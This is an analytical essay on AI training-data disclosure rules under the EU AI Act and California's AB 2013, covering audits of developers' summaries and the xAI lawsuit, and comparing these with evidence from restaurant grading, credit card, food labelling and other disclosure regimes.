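The AI Act and California's AB 2013 require developers to publish a separate document about training data, which system cards describe in little detail. The AI Act's requirement has applied to new models since August 2025 and AB 2013's since January 2026, so auditors can compare what developers disclosed voluntarily with what they publish when a law requires it.

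### The European template

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must base their "sufficiently detailed" training-data summary on a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to Recital 107, in the Act's preamble, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise and enforce their rights. Under the recital, the summary should also take account of trade secrets and be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed".

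Copyright holders want detail while developers want secrecy, so most of the law's practical effect depends on the template. The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) nine days before the duty took effect, after a consultation that received more than 430 responses. The Commission expects the summary to serve copyright holders and other readers, including researchers, people whose personal data went into a model, and companies that want to judge how diverse a model's training data is before building on the model.

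| Part of the template | What the developer must give |
|---|---|
| 1. General information | The model and its EU release date; the size of each type of data, such as text or images, within one of three ranges; the kinds of content and the languages |
| 2.1 Public datasets | A name and link for each dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type; a general description of the rest |
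| 2.2 Private datasets | For data licensed from rightsholders, only whether there is any and of what type; for other private data, the names if they are publicly known |
| 2.3 Crawled websites | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour; the dates; the kinds of site; the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| 2.4 User data | Whether the developer trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services |
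| 2.5 Synthetic data | The AI models that generated it |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description, for example of books the developer scanned |
| 3. Processing | How the developer respected opt-outs from data mining and removed illegal content |

The Commission asked for the most detail about data that is already public and the least about private deals, partly because publishers already know about the licences they have sold. The size ranges are very broad. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two developers can tick the same box even if one used ten thousand times as much text as the other. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own version of the template, complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission had replaced precise figures with broad ranges.

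The list of domain names is the most specific part of the template. A developer whose crawler collected pages from 2 million websites would rank them by how much content each one supplied and list the top 10%, or 200,000. A small company with the same crawl could list only 1,000, because it can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The scope of this requirement caused some confusion, according to MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*. A list of 200,000 addresses is too long to read usefully, but a publisher could search it in seconds.

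However, the list covers only websites that the developer crawled or paid someone to crawl. Common Crawl, the public archive of the web, counts as a public dataset, so a developer that took all its web pages from it must name and link to the archive but does not have to list domains. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a domain that is not on the list. The Commission decided that naming individual works would go beyond a "summary". A lawyer at Pinsent Masons (2025) concluded that nobody may use the template to demand overly detailed information.

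### From one paragraph to eighty summaries

In the first months, the largest developers mostly ignored the template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces what OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published by December 2025 about the training data of their newest models, and each statement is a single short paragraph. OpenAI's covers GPT-5 in one sentence, which mentions information "publicly available on the internet" and information from partners, users and staff. Google's paragraph on Gemini 3 Pro closely follows the template's headings, from public datasets to synthetic data, but names no dataset or website. All three companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and Open Future argues that they thereby explicitly acknowledged the duty.

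In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and the Mozilla Foundation, searched for summaries to audit. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), they checked search engines, model pages, legal pages and technical reports. They found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria. They also assessed a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4, which resembled the template but did not mention the AI Act. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required, and Mistral had not replied.

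The number of published summaries rose quickly after 2 August 2026, when the AI Office became able to impose fines. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) appeared five days later. By 2 December, according to the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the researchers had found 80 summaries and judged that another 46 models needed one. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary in August, but by December ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek had also published theirs. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines mattered, though some companies may have needed a year to collect the information.

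The count of missing summaries is less certain than the count of published ones, because one summary may cover several models if its content would be identical, and the summary for a model adapted from another needs to cover only the extra training data. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the AI Accountability Lab acknowledges that this might be lawful if Luna is the base model for Sol. Four of the 46 models on the December list come from IBM, which had topped the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, so a company can evidently be open about its models without publishing a document that these auditors recognise as the required summary.

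The auditors may also have missed some summaries. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, and the auditors found the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral more or less by accident. The Commission's notice asks developers to publish the summary "in a clearly visible and accessible manner" and alongside the model wherever they distribute it. A rightsholder with only a few hours to search is unlikely to do better than auditors who spent months looking.

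### How the auditors grade a summary

Blankvoort and colleagues split the template into 242 metrics, with separate ones, for example, for whether a developer gives its name and whether it gives contact details. Each metric earns 1 point for a sufficient answer, half a point for a partly sufficient one and nothing otherwise, multiplied by a weight that reflects the question's importance. Suppose a developer names its crawler, gives only a vague collection period and leaves out the list of domains. If the weights were 1, 1 and 3, it would earn 1.5 points out of 5, or 30%.

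The points count toward two grades. The transparency grade combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade combines accessibility and comprehension, and is meant to show whether someone could act on the document.

By 2 December the auditors had graded 64 of the 80 summaries. Eleven earned B+ or better for usefulness, and only one of those, Adobe's, came from a large company. Twenty-seven got D+ or worse.

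| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Bria AI | 2 | B+ | A+ |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

Phi-4 had the worst result, a D and an F. In the field meant to explain whether Microsoft trained on public data, the document had the sentence "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which does not answer the question.

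The AI Accountability Lab explained the low usefulness grades in August. No developer had listed the domains it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which version. The archive publishes new versions regularly, so nobody could tell which pages were in the training data. Mistral did not name its crawler, so website owners could not block it by name. Several companies used wording such as "may use" for their filters against illegal content, so it is unclear whether they filtered anything for that model. Google published one document for a broad family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones that show real differences between related models.

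A low grade does not by itself mean that a developer broke the law, because the auditors count the template's optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward developers who volunteer more. However, the template does require a list of crawled domains from any developer that used its own crawler, so a developer that omits it has not followed the template.

Small developers may also score well partly because they have less to explain. The auditors drop questions that do not apply, so a developer that answers "no" to a section's opening question faces few further tests. Bria scored 100% for transparency on crawling, but it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires almost no detail about that. The Swiss AI Initiative and Hugging Face also scored 100% there, apparently because they had done no crawling of their own. SpeakLeash, which had crawled websites, scored 84% for transparency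 and 51% for usefulness on that section. The audit, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), argues that if small teams can produce a good summary, well-funded companies certainly can. The small teams' results do show that the form is manageable, but not how much work it is for a company with its own crawlers, dozens of licences and a billion users.

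One researcher scored each summary, and a second reviewed the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weak evidence that the grades are reliable, because the second researcher was reviewing scores already assigned. Separate scoring would have shown how much the grades depend on who assigns them. The auditors also acknowledge that they had not yet tested their scheme with rightsholders, so a D+ for usefulness means that two specialists thought a rightsholder could do little with the summary.

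"Correctness" also cannot measure whether a summary is true. An evaluator can see that an answer is in the wrong field, as one of Hugging Face's was, or that it conflicts with another document. But a developer that falsely denied training on its users' conversations would probably get full marks for that section.

### California's shorter duty

AB 2013 lists what a developer's documentation must cover, including the data's sources, how the developer cleaned the data, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, but provides no template.

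Shen and colleagues traced how the bill changed after its introduction in January 2024. Early revisions expanded it to cover personal information, changes to datasets and dataset statistics. The Assembly's privacy committee argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data a product had been trained on, and the California Labor Federation wanted workers to know what was in the systems that might evaluate them.

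Industry groups objected that the bill was vague, technically difficult and careless with trade secrets. Legislators then replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary". Developers could report the number of data points as a general range, and some uses, such as operating aircraft, became exempt. Later amendments limited the law to generative AI, which excluded systems that rank job applicants without generating anything, probably much of the Labor Federation's concern.

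OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted statements when the law took effect. OpenAI's is a short document listing the same broad categories as its GPT-5 system card. The company adds that it takes steps to reduce personal information in the data and lets users opt out of training. Google wrote one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Google is vague about sources but admits that the datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright" and that some contain personal information. Anthropic's statement is the most detailed. In it, the company tries to address each item in the law and gives some information on how it acquired and processed the data.

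Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three documents is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. That seems right, though a careful customer can learn something from Google's admission, and a user can act on the opt-out in OpenAI's document the same day. The documents are also hard to compare because each company chose its own headings. In Europe, by contrast, every properly completed summary has the same tick box in the same place to show whether the developer trained on users' conversations.

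### A site owner's question

Suppose a woman has published 400 articles on local history on her own website and wants to know whether a company trained its model on them.

OpenAI's one-sentence description covers a writer's articles, along with nearly everything else on the web. A summary under California's law may give her a source and a collection period. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes the same point about an illustrator looking for one of her drawings, and adds that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

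A European summary could tell her more. If it named a particular version of Common Crawl, she could search that version for her web address. A match would prove that the developer had downloaded a collection containing her articles, but not that they survived filtering before training. If the developer used its own crawler, she could look for her domain in the published list. But a site with 400 articles would probably not be among the 200,000 largest of 2 million, and the owners of the 1.8 million unlisted sites couldn't tell from the list whether their sites had been crawled. She could then write to the developer, which might not reply.

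She needs a yes-or-no lookup, which Shen and colleagues call "membership access" and place in the middle of a five-level scale. The two levels below it are descriptions of the dataset and descriptions of its supply chain, meaning who collected the data and on what terms. The two levels above it are access to part of the data and access to all of it. Shen and colleagues then work out the lowest level that would serve each purpose of disclosure.

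| What somebody wants to know | Least disclosure that would answer it | Whether outsiders can check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the data includes personal information | Description of the dataset and its collection | Regulators may need the data itself, or complaints |
| Whether it includes my name and likeness | Lookup | Users can test whether the model reveals them, but cannot rule out their use |
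| Whether it includes my copyrighted work | Lookup | Only with access to the data |
| Whether the developer had licences | Description of the supply chain | Hard; regulators may depend on complaints from owners |
| Whether it includes the questions from a test | Lookup | Partly, from how the model behaves on the test |
| Whether data workers received fair pay | Description of the supply chain | Consumers cannot |

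No current law requires a lookup, so Shen and colleagues' specification gap is one level wide for copyright and for a person's own data. The European list of domains narrows the gap a little, because owners of large websites can use it as a lookup.

A lookup would miss the same things as other searches of training data, such as copies on other sites and paraphrases. The developer would also have to run the search, and a copyright holder could not check a "no". OLMoTrace can show users the matching documents only because the Allen Institute's training data is public. A "yes" would help the copyright holder only if the law gave her a claim, which it does not where training on copyrighted work is lawful.

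The publisher Like Company, which runs news websites in Hungary, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court sent the EU Court of Justice several questions about copyright and AI. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the Court in November to treat the two questions about training as hypothetical. He found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also reasoned that training is not an online use of a press publication, so he might have given the same advice even with better evidence. The Court has not yet ruled.

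Szpunar thought the remaining questions relevant because the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer users' queries. The compulsory sections of the Commission's template cover training, so developers do not have to report material that a chatbot fetches while answering unless the model also learns from it. Even a complete summary would therefore not have told Like Company about the use that Szpunar considered relevant.

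### Why developers hold back

Reuters' *Analysis-EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) called training data one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. The commercial argument for secrecy is that finding good data takes money and time, and a competitor who could read a list of that data would benefit from the work for free.

xAI took this argument to court. It sued California's attorney general at the end of December 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its claim that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague. It also argued that the law does not explain how the information would help consumers, which leaves competitors as the real beneficiaries. Shen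 and colleagues note how close this comes to their own criticism, although they want more informative disclosures and xAI wants none.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's training-data disclosure law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him as writing that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), the judge found "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", which is less than the likelihood of success that a company must show to get an injunction. xAI appealed. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported California's argument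 that the law serves an important governmental interest in informing the public. The appeals court heard argument on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

The published summaries give the trade-secret argument little support. A competitor could have guessed everything in OpenAI's and Google's Californian statements. xAI itself has published European summaries for two Grok models, and they received slightly better usefulness grades than OpenAI's. However, those summaries may omit whatever xAI regards as secret, and a more demanding law could do more damage.

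Open Future goes further and argues that even a full European summary would reveal no real secrets, because all the big developers train on roughly everything publicly available and their lists of top domains would be nearly identical. Nobody could test this in August because nobody had published a list. If it is true, competitors cannot be companies' main worry. Open Future suggests that companies are waiting for someone else to publish first, or don't want to confirm how much they all took.

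The risk of lawsuits is probably a stronger motive. A summary that names a dataset of pirated books, or a newspaper that forbids crawling, gives the owners evidence they would otherwise struggle to get. Shen and colleagues note that a rational developer may prefer the small penalty for poor disclosure to the much larger liability that full disclosure could bring under copyright or privacy law. In California, the statute that would probably apply sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. In the EU, the maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €300 million for a company with €10 billion in revenue, so staying silent risks a much larger fine there.

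For new models, cost is the weakest of the three reasons, since small teams have completed the form. It matters more for old models, because a developer may have kept poor records of data it collected years ago. The Commission lets developers of models released before August 2025 explain gaps that would take disproportionate effort to fill.

Few of the audited developers have responded directly to their grades. Blankvoort and colleagues offered to discuss the results with the four developers that had published labelled summaries by January. Only the Swiss AI Initiative, which had the best score, had replied by the time they wrote. It acknowledged the problems they had identified and promised to take them into account in its next summary.

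### Who checks the summaries

The AI Office can now demand documents, inspect models and order corrections. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Requests that reached OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in late August reportedly concerned security, including tests for cyberattack capabilities and plans for models that break out of containment (Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026)). This fits the expectation in Borak's *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (2026) that the office would take up safety and security first.

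The AI Accountability Lab reported in December, citing Euractiv, that the EU's AI Office was investigating whether developers had complied with the requirement to publish training-data summaries. Missing summaries and domain lists should be fairly easy to identify, since the office only has to compare a document with the template. Checking whether a summary is true takes far more effort, and the Commission has said that the office will not check whether a developer used particular works.

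No California agency has a comparable job, because AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to any. The attorney general would probably have to sue under the state's general unfair competition law, with few staff who understand AI. Private parties could sue under the same law, but only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they could not collect civil penalties. A novelist whose books were used to train a model without permission lost something because of the copying rather than the missing disclosure, so she would do better to sue for copyright infringement. Shen and colleagues use "enforcement gap" for the difference between what the law requires and what anyone will enforce, and compare it with American food labeling, where regulators also left most of the checking to companies.

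Regulators can seldom tell whether a summary is true by querying the model, so even a well-staffed one will depend on tips from the people who assembled, sold or labelled the data. These people can report to the AI Office through its complaint tool or its separate whistleblower tool.

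## What changed after disclosure laws took effect

An audit can show that a model card is empty or a training-data summary is vague, but not whether the duty to publish it changed anyone's conduct. To test that, researchers compare what people and firms did before and after a law took effect, preferably alongside a similar group the law did not cover. If food poisoning falls by 20% in a county that adopts a law and by 5% in counties that do not, the law may have caused the 15-point difference. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. The best-known result in this literature depends heavily on that assumption.

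### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County's restaurant grading rule took effect in January 1998, two months after a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie reported that inspection scores rose by about 5%. Revenue had not depended on a restaurant's score before the rule, but afterwards a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than one with a B. They also reported that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%, relative to the rest of California and to digestive illnesses that food does not cause.

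Some cities in the county took months to make posting compulsory, and until then their restaurants could choose whether to display the card. Hygiene improved almost as much in those cities as where posting was compulsory. This fits the unravelling argument that firms will disclose voluntarily, though owners may have expected posting to become compulsory soon.

The health result mattered most, because scores can also rise when inspectors become more lenient. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) counted nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world that adopted grades after the study that reported it was published. Officials and commentators had cited that study in 61% of the adoption debates that the three researchers identified.

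Ho and colleagues then showed that the fall in illness probably had another cause. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, near the peak of one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. Most of it seems to have come from contaminated eggs at a single large ranch, and it struck the south of the state. Egg producers responded with testing and vaccination, and cases fell across the region, including in Orange County, which had no restaurant grades. These are the reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people:

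| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles adopts grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also ran Jin and Leslie's model as if the other southern counties had adopted grades, and it produced the same "effect" there. The model wrongly assumed that food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. When Ho and colleagues corrected this assumption and compared Los Angeles with the other southern counties, the estimated effect was about zero.

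Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California but pronounced compared with the centre and north of the state. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. That could explain part of the fall after 1998, but not why cases started falling two or three years before anyone posted a grade. Ho and colleagues looked for such spillovers and found no significant ones. But their estimates are imprecise because few people go to hospital with food poisoning, so a benefit of about 10% remains possible.

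The re-examination did not cover the other two results, so the evidence that diners responded to the grades and that scores rose still stands. However, inspectors decide the scores, so higher scores may not mean cleaner restaurants.

### How inspectors arrive at an A

Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, had already studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten other American jurisdictions. San Diego has graded restaurants since 1947 and requires 90 points out of 100 for an A. In the latest round of inspections, 703 establishments scored exactly 90 and two scored 89. Of 8,941 graded restaurants, eight had a B and none had a C.

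Part of the explanation may be that restaurants aim for 90. Owners can also pay $142 an hour for a new inspection, and nearly a quarter of the restaurants that scored below 90 had an A within a day. But inspectors have some discretion over how many points to deduct, and one told the *Los Angeles Times* in 1980 that he usually warned a restaurant that was about to get an 89.

San Diego's inspection scores contained useful information. A restaurant that scored 95 or more had an 80% chance of doing so again at its next inspection, compared with 47% for one that had scored lower. The letter grade on the door hid this difference because both kinds of restaurant usually had an A.

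New York, which introduced grades in 2010, had the opposite problem. Its grades varied widely, but a restaurant's score predicted little about its cleanliness a year later. Ho thinks that the city's complicated scoring rules made inspectors inconsistent. He found no discernible fall in food poisoning, but he was writing only two years after grading began. He also found that inspectors spent more time settling the grades of fairly safe restaurants and less on the riskiest ones. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (2015), a draft evaluation from New York University, found, however, that restaurants complied better with food-safety rules, though grades did not significantly raise their revenue.

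Los Angeles tried to make its restaurant hygiene grades stricter in 2017 by taking three extra points from any restaurant with more than one four-point violation. A restaurant with two of these and a two-point violation would previously have scored 90, an A, but scores 87 under the new rule. If the inspector records one of the four-point violations as a minor one worth two points, the restaurant scores 92. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, found that inspectors became 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction when the new rule made the letter grade depend on the choice. The inspectors who did this seemed to be stricter than their colleagues when no grade depended on the decision.

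Disclosure may work better when scores appear where customers look for restaurants. San Francisco and the review site Yelp added hygiene scores to restaurants' Yelp pages, and *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by another 9%, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to get a second one. These results show the effects of displaying the scores, which inspectors still produced.

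### Credit card statements and credit card fees

The American CARD Act of 2009 allows a rare comparison between a disclosure duty and a direct rule because it contains both. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues followed 160 million accounts at the eight largest American banks from 2008 to 2012. They compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law did not cover but which banks market and screen in much the same way. Fees, interest charges and borrowing on the two kinds of card had moved together before the law.

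The disclosure duty required monthly statements to show how long the debt would last, and what it would cost, if the customer made only minimum payments. Statements also had to show the monthly payment that would clear the debt in 36 months. A customer who owed $3,000 at 15% interest would learn that this meant paying $104 a month, including about $744 in interest over the three years.

After the CARD Act required credit card statements to show the monthly payment that would clear the balance in 36 months, the share of customers paying at that rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, from a base of 5.3%. Agarwal and colleagues could not tell whether these customers would otherwise have paid less or more, and they found no evidence that total payments changed. At most, the disclosure saved borrowers $57 million a year. Many customers who banked online may never have seen it, because they had to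 open the full statement to find it.

The law also stopped banks from charging fees for going over a credit limit unless customers had agreed to them in advance, and it restricted other fees. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that these limits saved borrowers $11.9 billion a year. People with poor credit scores saved the most, about $58 per account. Banks did not appear to recover the money by raising interest or lending less. The estimates are consistent with banks recovering up to 61% of it, but even then borrowers would have kept about $4.6 billion, some 80 times the most the disclosure could have saved them.

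The main doubt is how long the effect lasted, since the data end about two years after the rules began. The comparison is also a little unfair to disclosure, since a few lines on a statement cannot give people the money to pay off a debt. But the rule on over-limit fees did not require customers to read anything, so even those who ignored it stopped paying the fee.

### Trans fat

Trans fat raises the risk of heart disease, and food manufacturers once made much of theirs by hardening vegetable oil. From 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required nutrition labels to list the amount. CDC (2012), the federal public health agency, reported that blood levels of trans fats in white American adults fell 58% between 2000 and 2009. USDA Economic Research Service's *Blood Levels of Trans Fats Among American Adults Fell* gives a 52.5% drop for adults overall, over nearly the same period.

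These figures have no comparison group, because the rule covered the whole country. *Dramatic Drop in U.S. Trans Fat Levels* (Food Safety News, 2012) reports that publicity about heart disease and the prospect of FDA action had prompted a switch to healthier oils before the rule applied. Food Poisoning Bulletin lists local bans over the same years, including one on trans fats in New York City's restaurants. The label probably caused some of the drop, but nobody can tell how much from the blood tests alone. Companies that changed their recipes in anticipation of the label were arguably responding to the law too.

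Studies of recipes show more clearly what manufacturers did. Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues pooled research on food labelling in *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (2018). In the six studies of reformulation, labelling cut trans fat by 64.3% and sodium by 8.9% but had no significant effect on total calories or saturated fat, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Study* (2019). Manufacturers could replace the trans fat in a biscuit with another oil and barely change the product, but cutting its calories would have changed it substantially.

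Other studies found more limited effects. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a later review, found an effect on trans fat only for labels that endorse healthier products. It attributes the small effects of voluntary schemes to companies being able to label only the products that are healthy or easy to change. In Brazil, the share of packaged foods containing industrial trans fat fell from 51% to 36% between 2010 and 2013, after the government tightened the criteria for "trans-fat-free" claims. But *Trans-Fat Labeling in Packaged Foods Sold in Brazil* found that the decline was significant only for bread, cereals and similar products.

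American labels also have a threshold, like the cutoff score for a restaurant's A grade. A manufacturer may print zero if a serving has less than half a gram of trans fat, so someone who eats three servings with 0.4 grams each consumes 1.2 grams while the labels total zero. A company that cuts a serving from 0.6 grams to 0.4 can advertise zero, but one that makes the same reduction from 2.0 to 1.8 gains very little.

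### Pay gaps and toxic emissions

Since 2018 British employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish the gap between men's and women's average hourly pay on a government website. The economists Emma Duchini, Stefania Simion, Arthur Turrell and Jack Blundell compared these employers with slightly smaller ones and estimated that the duty closed about a fifth of the gap, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. Whether this counts as a success may depend on whether the goal was to narrow the gap or to raise women's pay.

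The estimate covers only a few years and is most informative about firms near the threshold. The published figure can also mislead because it does not compare people doing the same job. An airline that pays men and women equally within each job will still report a large gap if most of its pilots are men, and it could shrink the gap by outsourcing its cabin crew.

American factories report their emissions each year to the Toxics Release Inventory, and the reported total fell by nearly half in roughly the first ten years. It is unclear how much of that drop disclosure caused, because the total has no comparison group and pollution laws were becoming stricter at the same time. The economists Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found better evidence in the stock market. Companies whose share prices fell most when the first figures were published went on to cut their emissions more than other firms in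 their industries. Investors' reactions may have prompted these cuts, though these companies may also have had the most waste to eliminate.

How much emissions actually fell is in dispute. A plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a certain amount in a year, which for many chemicals is 10,000 pounds. A plant that uses 11,000 pounds of a solvent might release 4,000 pounds of it into the air. If the plant cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, about 3,600 will still escape, but its reported emissions may drop from 4,000 pounds to none. Lori Bennear, an environmental economist, estimated that thresholds like this could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always show up in the readings.

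### Sesame and cancer warnings

Food labels in the United States have had to declare sesame as an allergen since January 2023. Bakeries that used sesame in some products would have had to clean their equipment thoroughly to keep traces out of the others. Some decided instead to add a little sesame flour to everything and list it as an ingredient, the Associated Press reported shortly before the law took effect. The evidence comes from reports by companies and families rather than measurements, so it is hard to tell how many products changed. The labels were accurate and easy to understand, and people with a sesame allergy could see from them that they could no longer eat bread they had previously bought safely.

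California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, is a much older example. It requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state links to cancer or reproductive harm. Private citizens can sue over a missing warning and keep a quarter of the penalty, which can reach $2,500 a day for each violation. As Takáts's model of bank reporting would predict, businesses put up signs in car parks, hotels and furniture shops that give visitors hardly any idea of how large the risk is. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers needed a warning too, and the state exempted coffee the following year.

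Yet companies sometimes change a product to avoid having to display a warning. When California listed a chemical found in some caramel colourings, Coca-Cola and Pepsi had their suppliers change how they made the colouring so that the drinks would not need a cancer label. Customers would have noticed the warning on a can of cola, but a car park owner has no such reason to avoid a sign that every other car park displays.

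### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The rule is not a law, but it resembles a legal duty to get consent, without the worst features of cookie banners. The request appears once per app, in a standard box with two buttons. Someone who refuses can keep using the app, and the phone withholds the identifier that advertisers use to recognise the device.

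Most people refused to allow tracking. Estimates of the share who allowed it ranged from about a quarter to just under half, depending on the analytics firm and whom it counted. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in early 2022 that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year, more than 8% of its 2021 revenue. Meta opposed the rule and had reason to stress the damage.

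Guy Aridor and colleagues tested the effect on advertising by comparing two kinds of Facebook ads. The first kind aims for purchases on the advertiser's own website, so Facebook needs tracking data to learn which ads work. The second aims only for clicks, which Facebook can count without that data. After Apple's change, the share of viewers who clicked fell by more than a third for the first kind relative to the second.

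Apple's prompt did not end tracking. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues examined 1,759 apps before and after the change and found about the same number of tracking tools in them. A few apps had started to recognise phones from technical details, which Apple forbids. In 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million because the way it introduced the prompt burdened other companies' apps more than its own. A company that controls the phone can enforce users' choices far better than a regulator can, but it may also have a commercial interest in what users choose.

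### What the successes had in common

Most disclosures that changed conduct gave one figure or asked one question that meant the same thing everywhere, such as grams of trans fat, a percentage pay gap or permission to track. A simple format is not enough on its own. San Diego's letter grades were as simple as those in Los Angeles, but they could not help diners choose between restaurants that all had an A.

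Shoppers could also buy another brand of biscuit, and manufacturers could buy another oil. Borrowers who could afford only the minimum payment had no such alternative, however clearly their statements showed what paying the minimum would cost.

Disclosure also works better when readers can penalize the discloser. Restaurants lost revenue, polluters lost market value, and apps lost the identifier. Disclosure does less for readers with less power. Ho and colleagues cite research on nursing homes, where report cards led patients to choose better-rated homes but the effect was "minimal". Pressure on the discloser can also backfire. Ho and colleagues cite a study of heart surgery report cards which concluded that the cards made patients as a group worse off because of how hospitals selected whom to treat. A surgeon can improve a published death rate by turning away the sickest people as well as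 by operating better.

Finally, someone has to check the disclosed figures, and American nutrition labels show how easily checking can lapse. Shen and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, report that the FDA sampled products at random in 1994 and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Consumers cannot sue under federal law, but competitors can. The juice company POM Wonderful, for example, sued Coca-Cola, alleging that it misrepresented the pomegranate content of one of its drinks.

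An error in a label's vitamin figure may go unnoticed for years because nobody else measures it. But the CDC could test people's blood for trans fat without relying on the labels.

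## Redesigned duties: what has been tried and what AI rules could use

In *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015), the American law professor Lauren Willis proposed that regulators judge what firms tell consumers by its results, testing customers instead of checking documents. The blood tests judged trans fat labels by their results in the same way.

### Testing customers instead of wording

Under Willis's proposal, a bank could explain an account however it liked, but it would have to show that enough of its customers understood the costs when they signed up. Independent testers would question a random sample. Suppose the rule required 80% of customers to know roughly what a $50 overdraft would cost them over a week. A sample of 400 would estimate the true share to within about four percentage points. A bank that failed could rewrite its leaflet or retrain its staff. It could also drop a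 fee that customers didn't understand, which rules about wording give it no reason to do.

Willis had studied American overdraft rules, where careful wording achieved little. Since 2010 banks have needed a customer's agreement before charging for overdrafts on debit card purchases, and they can ask for it with a form that the Federal Reserve tested on consumers. The Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, surveyed people who had agreed, and 60% said an important reason was to avoid a fee for declined purchases, although these carry no fee.

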